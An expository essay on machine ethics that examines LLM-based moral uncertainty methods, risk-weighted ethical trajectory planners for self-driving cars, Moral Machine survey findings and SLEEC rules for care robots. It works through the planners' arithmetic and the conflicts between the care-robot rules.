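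*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) gets the scores from a language model. In one task, a simulated agent has to find milk quickly in a room full of babies, some of them crying. The language model answers as a committed follower of each of five ethical frameworks, including consequentialism and deontology, and each time gives a probability to every possible move. The system, AMULED, combines these probabilities into a reward and uses it to retrain the agent. Dubey and colleagues report that this made the agent more consistent and adaptable, and reduced the need for handwritten ethical rewards.

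AMULED avoids the scale problem because each framework's probabilities add up to one. But a probability measures how confident the language model is in a move, not how much is at stake. The model might be 90% sure that an agent should walk around a puddle, and just as sure that it should walk around a baby. *MET* (2026), a method for moral reasoning in several languages, lets a language model choose among approaches to moral uncertainty, including maximising expected value and choosing the answer with the most credible support. The second approach also ignores the stakes, so the outcome could depend on which approach the model chooses.

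Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should change with the situation. They imagine FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save an unconscious patient in the room on the right or a store of scarce insulin in the room on the left. FROBO's utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, but that calculation relies on a hasty forecast that the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil therefore cut the utilitarian credence to a tenth when FROBO evaluates the left room and leave it unchanged for the right room.

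Using different credences for different actions can, oddly, lead the robot to choose an action that every framework ranks below another. They prove this for a broad class of methods. Suppose both frameworks favoured the left room, the utilitarian one by 10 to 8 and the deontological one by 2 to 1, and each started with a credence of 0.5. The right room scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. For the left room, the utilitarian credence falls to 0.05, or about 0.09 after rescaling the two credences to add up to one. The left room therefore scores 0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × 2 ≈ 2.7, so FROBO goes right.

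Szabo and Modgil don't think this is necessarily a flaw. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. But a simpler way to handle a doubtful forecast is to include the doubt in the forecast. If FROBO assigns a 50% chance to the blockade ending soon, its utilitarian score for saving the insulin should already be lower. Its credence in utilitarianism can stay the same, because the uncertainty is about a fact.

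## A self-driving car that weighs several principles of risk

A car on an ordinary road almost never knows exactly how many people each action will harm, as the simulated trolley agents did. If it moves half a metre to the left to pass a cyclist, it slightly reduces the risk to the cyclist but slightly increases the risk that its passengers will be hit by an oncoming truck. Usually no one is hurt, but a fleet of cars makes this choice millions of times, so how it chooses affects who gets injured. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that weighs several ethical principles every time the car picks a path.

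### From candidate paths to a risk for each person

A planner is the part of a car's software that decides where to drive next. This one repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. Generate many candidate paths for the next two seconds, and calculate the risk that each puts on every road user the car has detected.
2. Sort the paths into levels of validity. A path drops to a lower level if, for example, it leads to a collision or its risk exceeds a set limit.
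3. Calculate a cost for each path in the highest level that contains any.
4. Follow the cheapest path until the next round.

The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person, R = p × H. A neural network supplies the probability by predicting where everyone else will go and how uncertain each prediction is. The risk changes from moment to moment along a path, so the planner uses the highest value for each person.

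Harm runs from 0 (nobody is hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). Geisslinger and colleagues estimated it from American crash records, using the probability of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A, hit by road user B, the change is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a car of 1,500 kilograms at 15 metres per second runs into a cyclist travelling the same way at 5. If the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The model also uses a separate harm curve for people without a vehicle around them.

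The planner ignores property damage and people's age and gender. It includes injuries, which the casualty counts on the burning train leave out, but Geisslinger and colleagues decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

### Four principles in one sum

A path's total cost includes discomfort and lost time, but the ethical part is the cost of risk:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

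Here n is the number of road users, and the weights w determine how much each principle counts.

- J_B, the Bayes principle, is the average risk of all road users. It is the consequentialist part of the sum.
- J_E, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between two road users.
- J_M, the maximin principle, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. The idea of protecting the worst-off comes from the philosopher John Rawls.
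- J_R, the responsibility principle, adds up r × R for all road users, where r is a person's share of responsibility for the danger.

The last term has a minus sign, so the planner gives less weight to the risk of someone who caused the danger. To identify who did, it calculates where each road user could physically and legally go. A cyclist who runs a red light and risks a collision in a place they had no right to enter gets a higher r. Motor vehicles always carry a small r because their mass endangers others. The value stays below 1, so the car never ignores anyone's risk completely and never gains by increasing it. But Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

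In his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) argues for combining three principles by showing how each can go wrong when used alone. In each of these cases, one principle favours option A and the other two favour option B.

| Option A | Option B | Favours A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of harm 1.0 to one person, no risk to the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 to each | Bayes |
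| Certain harm of 1.0 to both | 10% chance of harm 0.1 to one, no risk to the other | Equality |
| Certain harm of 0.6 to one and 0.5 to the other | 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each | Maximin |

The equality case is the most convincing, since hardly anyone would injure two people as badly as possible to keep them equal. The maximin case is more debatable, because many people might well prefer two certain but moderate injuries to an even chance of the worst injury.

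### Two paths past a cyclist

Suppose a car is driving between a cyclist on its right and a truck on its left. Path A leaves more room for the truck, and path B leaves more room for the cyclist. The example uses risks far higher than those on a real road to keep the arithmetic readable.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's occupant | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 |
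| Average risk | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Difference in risk | 0.04 | 0 |
| Highest risk | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Path A has the lower average risk, while path B is more equal and better for whoever faces the higher risk. If we measure the worst-off person's position by risk for now, the difference in cost is

cost(A) − cost(B) = −0.01 w_B + 0.04 w_E + 0.01 w_M,

so the car takes path A only if w_B is greater than 4w_E + w_M. With equal weights it takes path B. Geisslinger's thesis uses weights of 0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin, which give −0.0053 + 0.0048 + 0.0035 = 0.003, so the car still takes path B. If we remove the equality principle, it switches to path A. The principle with the smallest weight decides the matter.

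The car still chooses path B if the cyclist is at fault. If the cyclist has just run a red light and r is 0.5, the averages fall to 0.025 for path A and 0.0375 for path B. This helps path A slightly, but not enough to change the choice for any r below 1. The discount applies only to the Bayes term, so under the other two principles, a cyclist at fault is protected as much as an innocent one.

The real planner's maximin principle compares harms instead of risks, which can change which path it favours. Suppose the worst harm anyone could suffer on path A is 0.6. The occupant's risk of 0.05 on path B could be a 10% chance of harm 0.5 or a 5% chance of harm 1.0. Maximin still favours path B in the first case but favours path A in the second, even though every risk in the table is the same in both cases.

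Geisslinger and colleagues added the power γ because real collision probabilities are tiny, so a harm value without it would far outweigh the other terms. If the greatest harm is 0.6 on path A and 0.5 on path B, the gap is 0.1 when γ is 1, which is ten times the gap in average risk. When γ is 10, the gap is about 0.005, which is half the gap in average risk. Choosing γ therefore amounts to choosing a weight, a version of the scale problem that the trolley agents had.

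### A limit that can give way

Before it compares costs, the planner sets aside every path whose risk is above a limit. Geisslinger tested this on a country road where the car came up behind a slow scooter while trucks approached in the other lane. Without a limit, the car overtook because the cost of driving below its target speed outweighed the risk, but with a limit of one ten-millionth it stayed behind the scooter, even though the planner had no specific rule about overtaking.

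If every path exceeds the limit, the planner ignores the limit, comfort and speed, and chooses a path by risk alone. The car therefore always has a path to follow, but the limit doesn't guarantee anyone's safety.

*Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton et al., 2017) treats some duties as hard constraints and others as costs. A larger cost can outweigh a smaller one, but no benefit can justify breaking a hard constraint. In the example above, a constraint against exposing a cyclist to a risk above 0.055 would eliminate path A whatever the weights. As with the rules on the burning train, two hard constraints may together leave the car with no permissible path.

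Somebody also has to choose the number in each constraint. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review planners that prepare for events such as a sensor failure or another car cutting in. The review describes the task as minimising cost while keeping the chance of an unsafe situation within a "user-specified risk tolerance", and leaves social ethics to future work.

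### Two thousand simulated drives

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from Europe, the United States and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were dangerous situations designed by hand. The team compared their planner with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and with a standard planner that ignores risk.

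The first tests gave the principles equal weights. The thesis repeated these tests with the weights above and also tested each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from all simulated accidents. The figures for people in other vehicles are Geisslinger's total for everyone outside the car minus the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | Car's own occupants | Pedestrians and cyclists | People in other vehicles | Total |
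|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Weighted mix | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

The largest improvement comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner nearly halves total harm and more than halves harm to pedestrians and cyclists, probably because avoiding collisions to reduce the car's own risk also protects the people it would have hit.

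Replacing the selfish planner with the weighted mix reduces the harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 1.91. It raises the harm to the car's occupants by 0.51 and the harm to people in other vehicles by 1.07. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, but most of the increase falls on people in other vehicles, who didn't choose the planner.

These numbers give little support for combining principles. The mix does slightly better than Bayes alone for pedestrians and cyclists (1.50 against 1.58) and slightly worse overall, but differences this small could come from a single accident. Maximin, which is meant to protect the worst-off, does worse for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner. It ignores probability, so a car using it may steer away from a terrible but very unlikely crash and into a more likely one.

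Adding a risk limit of one hundred-thousandth helped more, reducing total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. With a limit ten times stricter, total harm rose to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects that the simulation caused this increase, because the other vehicles follow fixed routes and will drive into a car that slows down. The fixed routes also kept him from testing the responsibility principle, which only makes sense if other people can react.

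Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that Geisslinger's planner assesses risk only from the automated car's point of view. Suppose the automated car overtakes a slower one through its blind spot and cuts in. Its sensors track the slower car precisely, so the manoeuvre looks safe, but the other driver doesn't know the automated car is there. They also object that the planner overlooks differences in how badly a crash would hurt each side. This is unfair, since its harm formula treats a car and a cyclist very differently.

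Their own planner calculates each risk twice, once with the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once with its estimate of the other's uncertainty about the car. In 683 simulated scenarios, they tried minimising the car's own risk (the selfish setting), the others' risk (the altruistic setting), or the average of the two. Compared with the selfish setting, the average setting increased the car's risk by 7 to 9% and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8 to 22%. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk. It put the car in much more danger than the average setting did, without consistently making the others safer.

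The average setting also made the car drive more assertively when others could predict its movements. At a merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap if the other drivers were fairly sure what it would do, and otherwise slowed down and waited for a wider one. However, Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at three levels, whereas a real car would have to estimate it. The simulated drivers also didn't react to the car.

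### Nine questions about two strangers

The weights of 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35 come from an online survey that Geisslinger ran for his thesis. The survey doesn't mention cars. Each of its nine questions describes two people and asks which of two options distributes the risk better. The participants don't know which of the two they would be, an idea that also comes from Rawls.

One question offers these options:

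- In option A, the first person has an 80% chance of harm 0.6, and the second is safe.
- In option B, the first person has a 70% chance of harm 0.4, and the second has a 20% chance of harm 1.0.

The total risk is 0.48 for both options, so the Bayes principle favors neither. Option A is less equal by 0.4, but its greatest harm is lower by 0.4. Anyone who picks A must therefore give maximin more weight than equality. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights in this way, and after nine answers only a small range is left.

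Geisslinger used the answers of 247 people. For 81% of them, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, whereas random answers would fit about 7% of the time. This is good evidence that the three principles capture much of what people care about in such puzzles, though another set of principles might also fit. People whose answers fitted badly were invited to explain their reasoning, but none did.

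The survey is much weaker as a source of weights for a real car. Four in five participants were men, most were in their twenties and most were German, which Geisslinger says makes the results unrepresentative. He also points out that an average is a compromise, and that nobody asked the participants whether they could accept it.

The survey also treats harm differently from the planner. Its questions compare harms directly, which amounts to setting γ to 1, while the planner raises harm to a higher power to shrink it. A participant who gave maximin a third of the weight was therefore weighting a different quantity from the one the car calculates.

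### The Moral Machine and the German rules

MIT's Moral Machine website asked visitors to choose whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not avoid killing someone. For example, the car might kill a child if it stayed on course or a woman if it swerved. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) report in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that the website collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries or regions. The strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants also tended to save people who were obeying the law, women, the physically fit and those of high social status.

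In a 2018 paper, Edmond Awad and colleagues grouped countries with similar answers into three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster is mostly Latin America, plus France and some countries with historical ties to France. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets.

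Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out some of these preferences in 2017. As Geisslinger summarises its rules, designers should prevent dilemmas from arising and put people before animals and property. Designers must not count human lives against each other, sacrifice bystanders, or distinguish between people by features such as age and gender. The commission therefore shares the public's preference for saving people over pets, but not its preference based on age. European Union legislation of 2022 also forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. It prohibits a fully automated car from putting the people inside it ahead of those outside, which rules out the policy that Mercedes withdrew.

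Saving more lives is a harder case. Geisslinger interprets the ban on counting lives as allowing software that minimises injuries in general, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. On this reading, the software must reduce everyone's risk equally, and he thinks his planner does. In his own simulations, though, the benefits were unequal. Replacing the standard planner with the weighted mix reduced harm by 23% for the car's occupants, 51% for people in other vehicles and 81% for pedestrians and cyclists.

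### Who should be asked, and what

Critics of the Moral Machine say it forced people to discriminate. A visitor who thought age should make no difference still had to kill either the child or the adult. In a 2020 study, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added a third option, a car that ignores personal features, and participants preferred it. Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found in 2021 that people were outraged by cars that deliberately kill members of a particular group, even if they would have saved the other group themselves.

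Paulo, Bigman and colleagues point out that a car that ignores personal features still needs a rule for deciding what to do. It could choose at random, alternate between swerving and going straight, or always stay on course. They tested these three rules with dilemmas about age, gender and social status. Most participants preferred an impartial rule, and the most popular one was to stay on course.

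Paulo and colleagues illustrate an obvious flaw in that rule with a car heading for a mother and her child. Swerving either way would save one of them, while staying on course would kill both. The researchers suggest combining rules, so that the car first excludes the option that kills both and then chooses at random between the other two.

Some philosophers object more fundamentally that laypeople's opinions shouldn't settle life-and-death policy at all. A majority can be prejudiced, and the preference of Moral Machine respondents for people of high status looks like an example. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) replied to Bigman and Gray in *Nature*. The 2018 paper had already answered the broader objection by saying that policymakers don't have to follow the public but should know where it disagrees with them, because people may reject cars whose ethics they dislike. This is a good reason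 to run surveys, but it doesn't justify leaving out an answer that many people would have given.

Not all the critics want to leave the matter to experts. According to Hölzer's (2025) review, *Enter Technico*, Paulo and Kirchmair argue in a book on self-driving cars that the public has to decide whom the cars should save.

### Checking a path against people's reasons

A single cost also hides conflicts between principles. In the example of the cyclist and the truck, the planner would report that path B's cost was lower by 0.003, but not that path A was better under the Bayes principle. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier planners, including those of Thornton and Geisslinger, for not showing when their principles conflict. They propose a supervisor that checks the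 car's behaviour against the reasons of the people it affects.

Their companion paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025), cites similar criticism from Kirchmair and Paulo's *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023) about how designers select principles and resolve conflicts between them. Geisslinger's code is public and his cost function is a plain sum, so an engineer could easily record each term separately. This would fix part of the problem, but it wouldn't explain why the designer chose those principles and weights.

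Suryana and colleagues test their supervisor on a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road where the law forbids overtaking. A Tesla had been in this situation, and stayed behind the cyclist. The supervisor gives three stakeholders a score between 0 and 1:

- The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line.
- The driver's score falls after the car has followed the cyclist closely for 10 seconds.
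- The cyclist's score falls when the car comes too close or follows for too long.

If any score drops below 0.7, the car looks for a new path. In the simulation, the car with the ordinary controller stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car crossed into the other lane, overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds. The supervisor only triggers the search and doesn't decide whose reasons should take priority.

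The companion paper compares four paths: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights for the three stakeholders, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which path scored highest. Suryana and colleagues say they don't endorse breaking the law and want only to make the conflict visible.

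They call the situation an ethical dilemma, but it probably isn't one by the standard definition. A driver would like to arrive 17 seconds sooner, but nobody has a duty to make that happen. The cyclist's discomfort at having a car close behind is a better reason to act, and the car could legally relieve it by dropping back.

To stop designers from ignoring a stakeholder, the companion paper multiplies the scores by a "balance function" that falls as the weights become less equal. But for any given set of weights, the function multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number, so it can't change which path ranks first. If a designer gives the cyclist almost no weight, every path gets a low score, and the path that is worst for the cyclist may still rank first.

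The way the scores are calculated also involves ethical choices. Beyond the scores' thresholds, each metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score as much as each second of waiting lowers the driver's. On the simulated road, where each lane is 3.5 metres wide, a car driving down the middle of the oncoming lane would give the policymaker a score of about 0.705, just high enough not to trigger a new search. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer might consider only whether a car crosses the line, in which case a gradual score would be the wrong model.

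## A care robot whose rules contradict each other

Designers of care robots often write ethical requirements as rules instead of scores, and add exceptions where a simple rule would lead to something unkind or dangerous. These exceptions can conflict with other rules. For example, in the published rules for one home-care robot, an exception that lets the user refuse help conflicts with a rule about fires.

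### Rules with an "unless"

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe how to write such rules, which they call SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. A rule has the form "when this happens, then do that, unless something else is true". The "unless" clause, called a defeater, can switch off the rule or replace it.

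The example is a robot that helps people get dressed. Users, carers, lawyers, engineers and other stakeholders begin with a rule that respects the user's autonomy: when the user asks for open curtains, the robot opens them. But the user may be undressed, so the stakeholders add an exception, called a defeater, that makes the robot keep the curtains closed and explain why. This may badly upset the user, so they add a second defeater that makes the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. None of these versions has the robot offer a dressing gown, although its main job is to help people dress.

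Townsend and colleagues don't think a list of defeaters can ever be complete. For example, the robot could open the curtains for an undressed user at night with the lights off, because nobody can see in. They suggest stopping when another round of discussion would add nothing useful, and accept that some moral conflicts will remain.

A robot also needs an exact meaning for "unless". Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, point out that "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" doesn't tell us what happens if she is in Rome, since she might join remotely. SLEEC rules fill this gap by adding "in which case" and a different response. If C stands for a condition and O for an obligation, a rule with two defeaters becomes three ordinary statements of logic:

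- If C₀ and not C₁, then O₀.
- If C₀ and C₁ and not C₂, then O₁.
- If C₀ and C₁ and C₂, then O₂.

For the curtains, C₀ means that the user has asked for them to be opened, C₁ that the user is undressed and C₂ that the user is highly distressed. The robot's sensors determine which conditions are true, and standard logic software works out the obligation. In this translation, a later defeater applies only if all the earlier ones are true. This makes no difference here, because a distressed user who is dressed gets open curtains anyway, but it can matter a lot in other rules.

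### Five stages for the ALMI robot

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the whole development of a robot. Its example is the prototype from the ALMI project, a wheeled robot with an arm, which supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The project team worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose the robot's two tasks, which are helping to cook a simple pasta dish and calling for support after a fall or a fire.

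The process has five stages:

1. **Capabilities.** Engineers list what the robot can sense and do. A camera that can spot a fall also raises questions of privacy, and a robot that can spot a fall should have some way to call for help.
2. **Rules.** Stakeholders turn principles into something the robot can check. For autonomy, they use the user's assent, meaning agreement, which the robot can hear through voice recognition.
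3. **Checking the rules.** Software looks for conflicts and other faults.
4. **Building.** Engineers put the rules into the robot's training data and its controls.
5. **Verification.** Software checks whether a model of the robot obeys the rules.

A fault at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the team can't fix it, they should cancel the robot, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome. Their example has three rules:

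| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | Mealtime arrives | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is busy: remind them later |
| Smoke | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | |
| Fall | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not assent: do not call for 4 minutes |

The paper's table of rules gives four minutes for the ban in the fall rule, but its discussion of the conflict gives three. The example that follows uses four.

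### A fall followed by a fire

Suppose the user falls at 10:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later.

| Time | Event | With a four-minute ban | With a one-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The user falls and refuses help | No call until 10:04 | No call until 10:01 |
| 10:01 | The smoke alarm sounds | The robot may not call | The robot may call |
| 10:03 | The deadline for the smoke call | The robot still may not call | The robot has had two minutes to call |
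| 10:04 | | The ban ends, a minute too late | |

With the four-minute ban, the robot breaks the fall rule if it calls before 10:03 and the smoke rule if it waits until then. A faster or cleverer robot would face the same problem. The two rules are consistent in Marcus's sense, because a robot could obey both in a world where nobody falls just before a fire, but they form a rule conflict in any real home.

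More generally, if the ban lasts B minutes and the alarm sounds s minutes after the fall, the robot can obey both rules only if s + 2 > B. With a four-minute ban, the rules conflict if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. With a three-minute ban, they conflict only if it sounds within one minute. Calinescu and colleagues describe the conflict as covering any alarm during the ban, but if the alarm sounds late in the ban, the robot still has time to call after the ban ends.

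They propose cutting the ban to one minute. Then s + 2 is always greater than B, even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall. Any ban shorter than two minutes would also work.

The robot still has to call promptly. Suppose the alarm sounds at 10:00 and the robot puts off the call, which is due by 10:02. At 10:01:30 the user falls and refuses help, so the robot may not call until 10:02:30. It can no longer obey both rules, even though the ban on calling lasts only one minute. By Calinescu and colleagues' definition, the rules don't conflict, because a robot that called as soon as the alarm sounded would have obeyed both.

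### The person who cannot answer

The fall rule is also flawed when there is no fire. An unconscious person can't agree, so the robot treats them like someone who has refused. It isn't allowed to call for help during the ban, and the fall rule doesn't require it to call afterwards.

The repair adds a condition to the defeater. The ban now applies only if the person doesn't assent and is responsive.

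| Person on the floor | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Answers, but does not agree | Do not call for 4 minutes | Do not call for 1 minute |
| Does not respond | Do not call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The robot therefore needs a new ability, so the team must return to the first stage. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that the robot ask "Are you okay?" and use a neural network to check for a response. If the network mistakes a voice on the television for the user's, the robot may leave an unconscious person on the floor. If it misses a whispered "no", the robot may call for help against the user's wishes, which is usually a less serious mistake.

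A user may also be responsive but unable to decide, since the ALMI robot is for people with cognitive impairments and a fall can cause a head injury. If the user replies "Where am I?", the repaired rule treats the reply as a refusal because the user has responded without assenting.

### Two tools for checking the rules

A toolkit called SLEEC-TK finds the clash between the fall and smoke rules. It translates the rules into a mathematical language for processes that unfold over time, and a program then searches for sequences of events that cause problems. It detects conflicts between pairs of rules, as well as redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

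Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three. Suppose a robot must call within two minutes of a smoke alarm, must tell the user before any call, and must not speak to a sleeping user. If the user sleeps through the alarm, the robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

LEGOS-SLEEC, the other tool, examines the whole set of rules at once. It translates them into logic and looks for a possible sequence of events that satisfies them all. Besides conflicts and redundancies, it can detect rules that allow something harmful, or rules so strict that the robot can't do its job, such as the ban on calling for help for an unconscious person.

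LEGOS-SLEEC can find these last two faults only if people have written down which harms the robot must prevent and which tasks it must be able to do. If nobody had listed helping an unresponsive person as one of the robot's purposes, the software would not have flagged the ban.

### Who decided on one minute

The shorter, one-minute ban makes the timing consistent, but so would a ban of one second, which would give the user's refusal almost no weight, or one of 110 seconds, which would give it nearly twice as much weight as one minute does. People have to choose among these lengths. Calinescu and colleagues offer one minute as one possible repair, and their process includes asking stakeholders to help resolve such faults.

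The shorter ban applies to every fall, although the conflict arises only when there is also a fire. A user who slips on the kitchen floor, feels fine and wants to be left alone now has one minute of protection instead of four. After that, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call.

Consistent rules can also produce odd behaviour. If the alarm sounds ten seconds after the fall, the robot can obey both rules by waiting fifty seconds beside a person on the floor of a house that may be on fire. Hardly anyone would want this, since most people would agree that a fire outweighs the refusal. That agreement also makes the case a poor example of a moral dilemma.

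The conflict also arises partly because the engineers gave the robot a single action for calling emergency support, which it uses for both falls and fires. The user refused help with a fall but may not object to a call to the fire brigade. With separate actions, the robot could respect the refusal for four minutes and still report the fire at once.

Calinescu and colleagues list conflicts between values as an open problem. They want better ways for stakeholders to agree on priorities, and a clear test for when a set of rules is good enough.

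### A user who refuses medicine

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, study the conflict that arises when a user refuses medicine from a care robot. Respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal, but preventing harm may favour giving the medicine.

Townsend and colleagues map the decision on a "decision ladder", a diagram from research on how people work with machines. On the way up, the robot detects that the medicine is due, reminds the user, registers the refusal and checks how important the medicine is. At the top, autonomy has to be weighed against harm. Townsend and colleagues leave this to people such as doctors, carers and patients, who make the choice in advance and write the rules the robot follows. On the way down, the robot carries out the chosen action.

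The example produces four rules:

| Medicine | Circumstances | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Urgent, such as an asthma inhaler | Give it and call support immediately |
| Critical | Less urgent, such as an antibiotic | Wait two hours, then give it and call support |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Fewer than ten refusals in a row | Do not give it, and count the refusal |
| Not critical | Ten refusals in a row | Call support and restart the count |

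The rules above follow the paper's wording, but its code differs in two ways. In the code, two hours is only a deadline, so a robot that gave the antibiotic after one minute would obey the rule. The code also gives medicine of medium urgency a one-minute deadline, while the wording puts it in the two-hour group. A checking tool would examine the code, so stakeholders who had approved only the wording might get a robot that behaves differently from the one they approved.

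The user has only a small role in this interaction. None of the four rules requires the robot to ask why the user is refusing, and the reason can matter more than the type of medicine. Someone may refuse insulin because she has just injected it herself, and a second dose could kill her. Doctors generally accept that an adult who understands the consequences may refuse even life-saving treatment, but the rule for urgent medicine makes no exception for such a refusal.

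Townsend and colleagues don't claim that their priorities are morally correct. They leave stakeholder interviews to future work, so the four rules illustrate a method and aren't evidence of what patients or nurses want.

### From rules to a working robot

In the fourth stage, engineers train the ALMI robot on examples that obey or break the rules, such as cases where the user falls and does or does not give assent. They also add guardrails, separate software that can block or require an action while the robot is running. If the rules change, engineers can update the guardrails without retraining the whole robot.

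Calinescu and colleagues say that a more important rule, such as the one for smoke alarms, overrides the guardrail for falls. With this priority, the robot could report a fire even during a four-minute ban, so the shorter ban would be unnecessary. They also say that the guardrail blocks a call unless the user assents, but they don't mention whether the user is responsive. An engineer who followed this literally would reintroduce the flaw that affects unconscious people.

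The last stage is meant to catch such mistakes. In the paper's example, engineers design a robot that finishes its current task before responding to an emergency. The verification software finds a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the task and two more to get the user's assent, so it calls after five minutes instead of four. The engineers then have to change the design.

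### Seven hundred and fifty correct responses

Verification before use can't show how a robot will behave if its rules change later. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built software that applies SLEEC rules while a robot works (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). It monitors the situation, works out which obligations apply and sends them to the robot, where they override its other plans.

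The paper's scenario is a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre. Nine rules cover matters such as privacy during training, requests for medical data and snacks between meals. The researchers interviewed four experts about the rules and revised them after each interview. All four were academics who had published on SLEEC methods, so the interviews can't show whether patients or nurses would accept the rules.

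Even these experts disagreed about the purpose of one rule, which stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected autonomy, while another thought it merely met a legal requirement. De Sanctis and colleagues adopted the latter view.

They then generated 750 test cases by assigning random values to the conditions in the rules. In every case, the software's output matched the obligation they had worked out for it. The average delay was 76.1 milliseconds and the longest was 104, which is fast enough for a conversation or an exercise session. Delays grew with larger sets of rules, but processing the rules took only about 15 milliseconds for a set about as large as the biggest the researchers had found, which was for a car.

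This is good evidence that the software follows its rules, which is one of the three things a test can show. Because the expected answers came from the same rules, a robot with a bad rule would pass by doing the wrong thing, so passing doesn't show that the rules are right.

The rule for exercise sessions shows how this could happen. When the patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three defeaters, in this order:

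1. If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage them.
2. If the robot has already encouraged them, ask how they want to continue.
3. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues use Troquard's translation, in which a later defeater applies only if all the earlier ones are true. Suppose a patient finishes every repetition but hurts her knee on the last one. The first defeater is false, so the robot does not check the third and shows her the next exercise. The 750 tests would count this response as correct. In the language of the ALMI rules, however, one true defeater is enough to replace the basic response.

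De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot would not interrupt a session too readily, and they say other software should handle severe physical problems. That may be reasonable, but the patient's safety then depends on software that the test did not cover.

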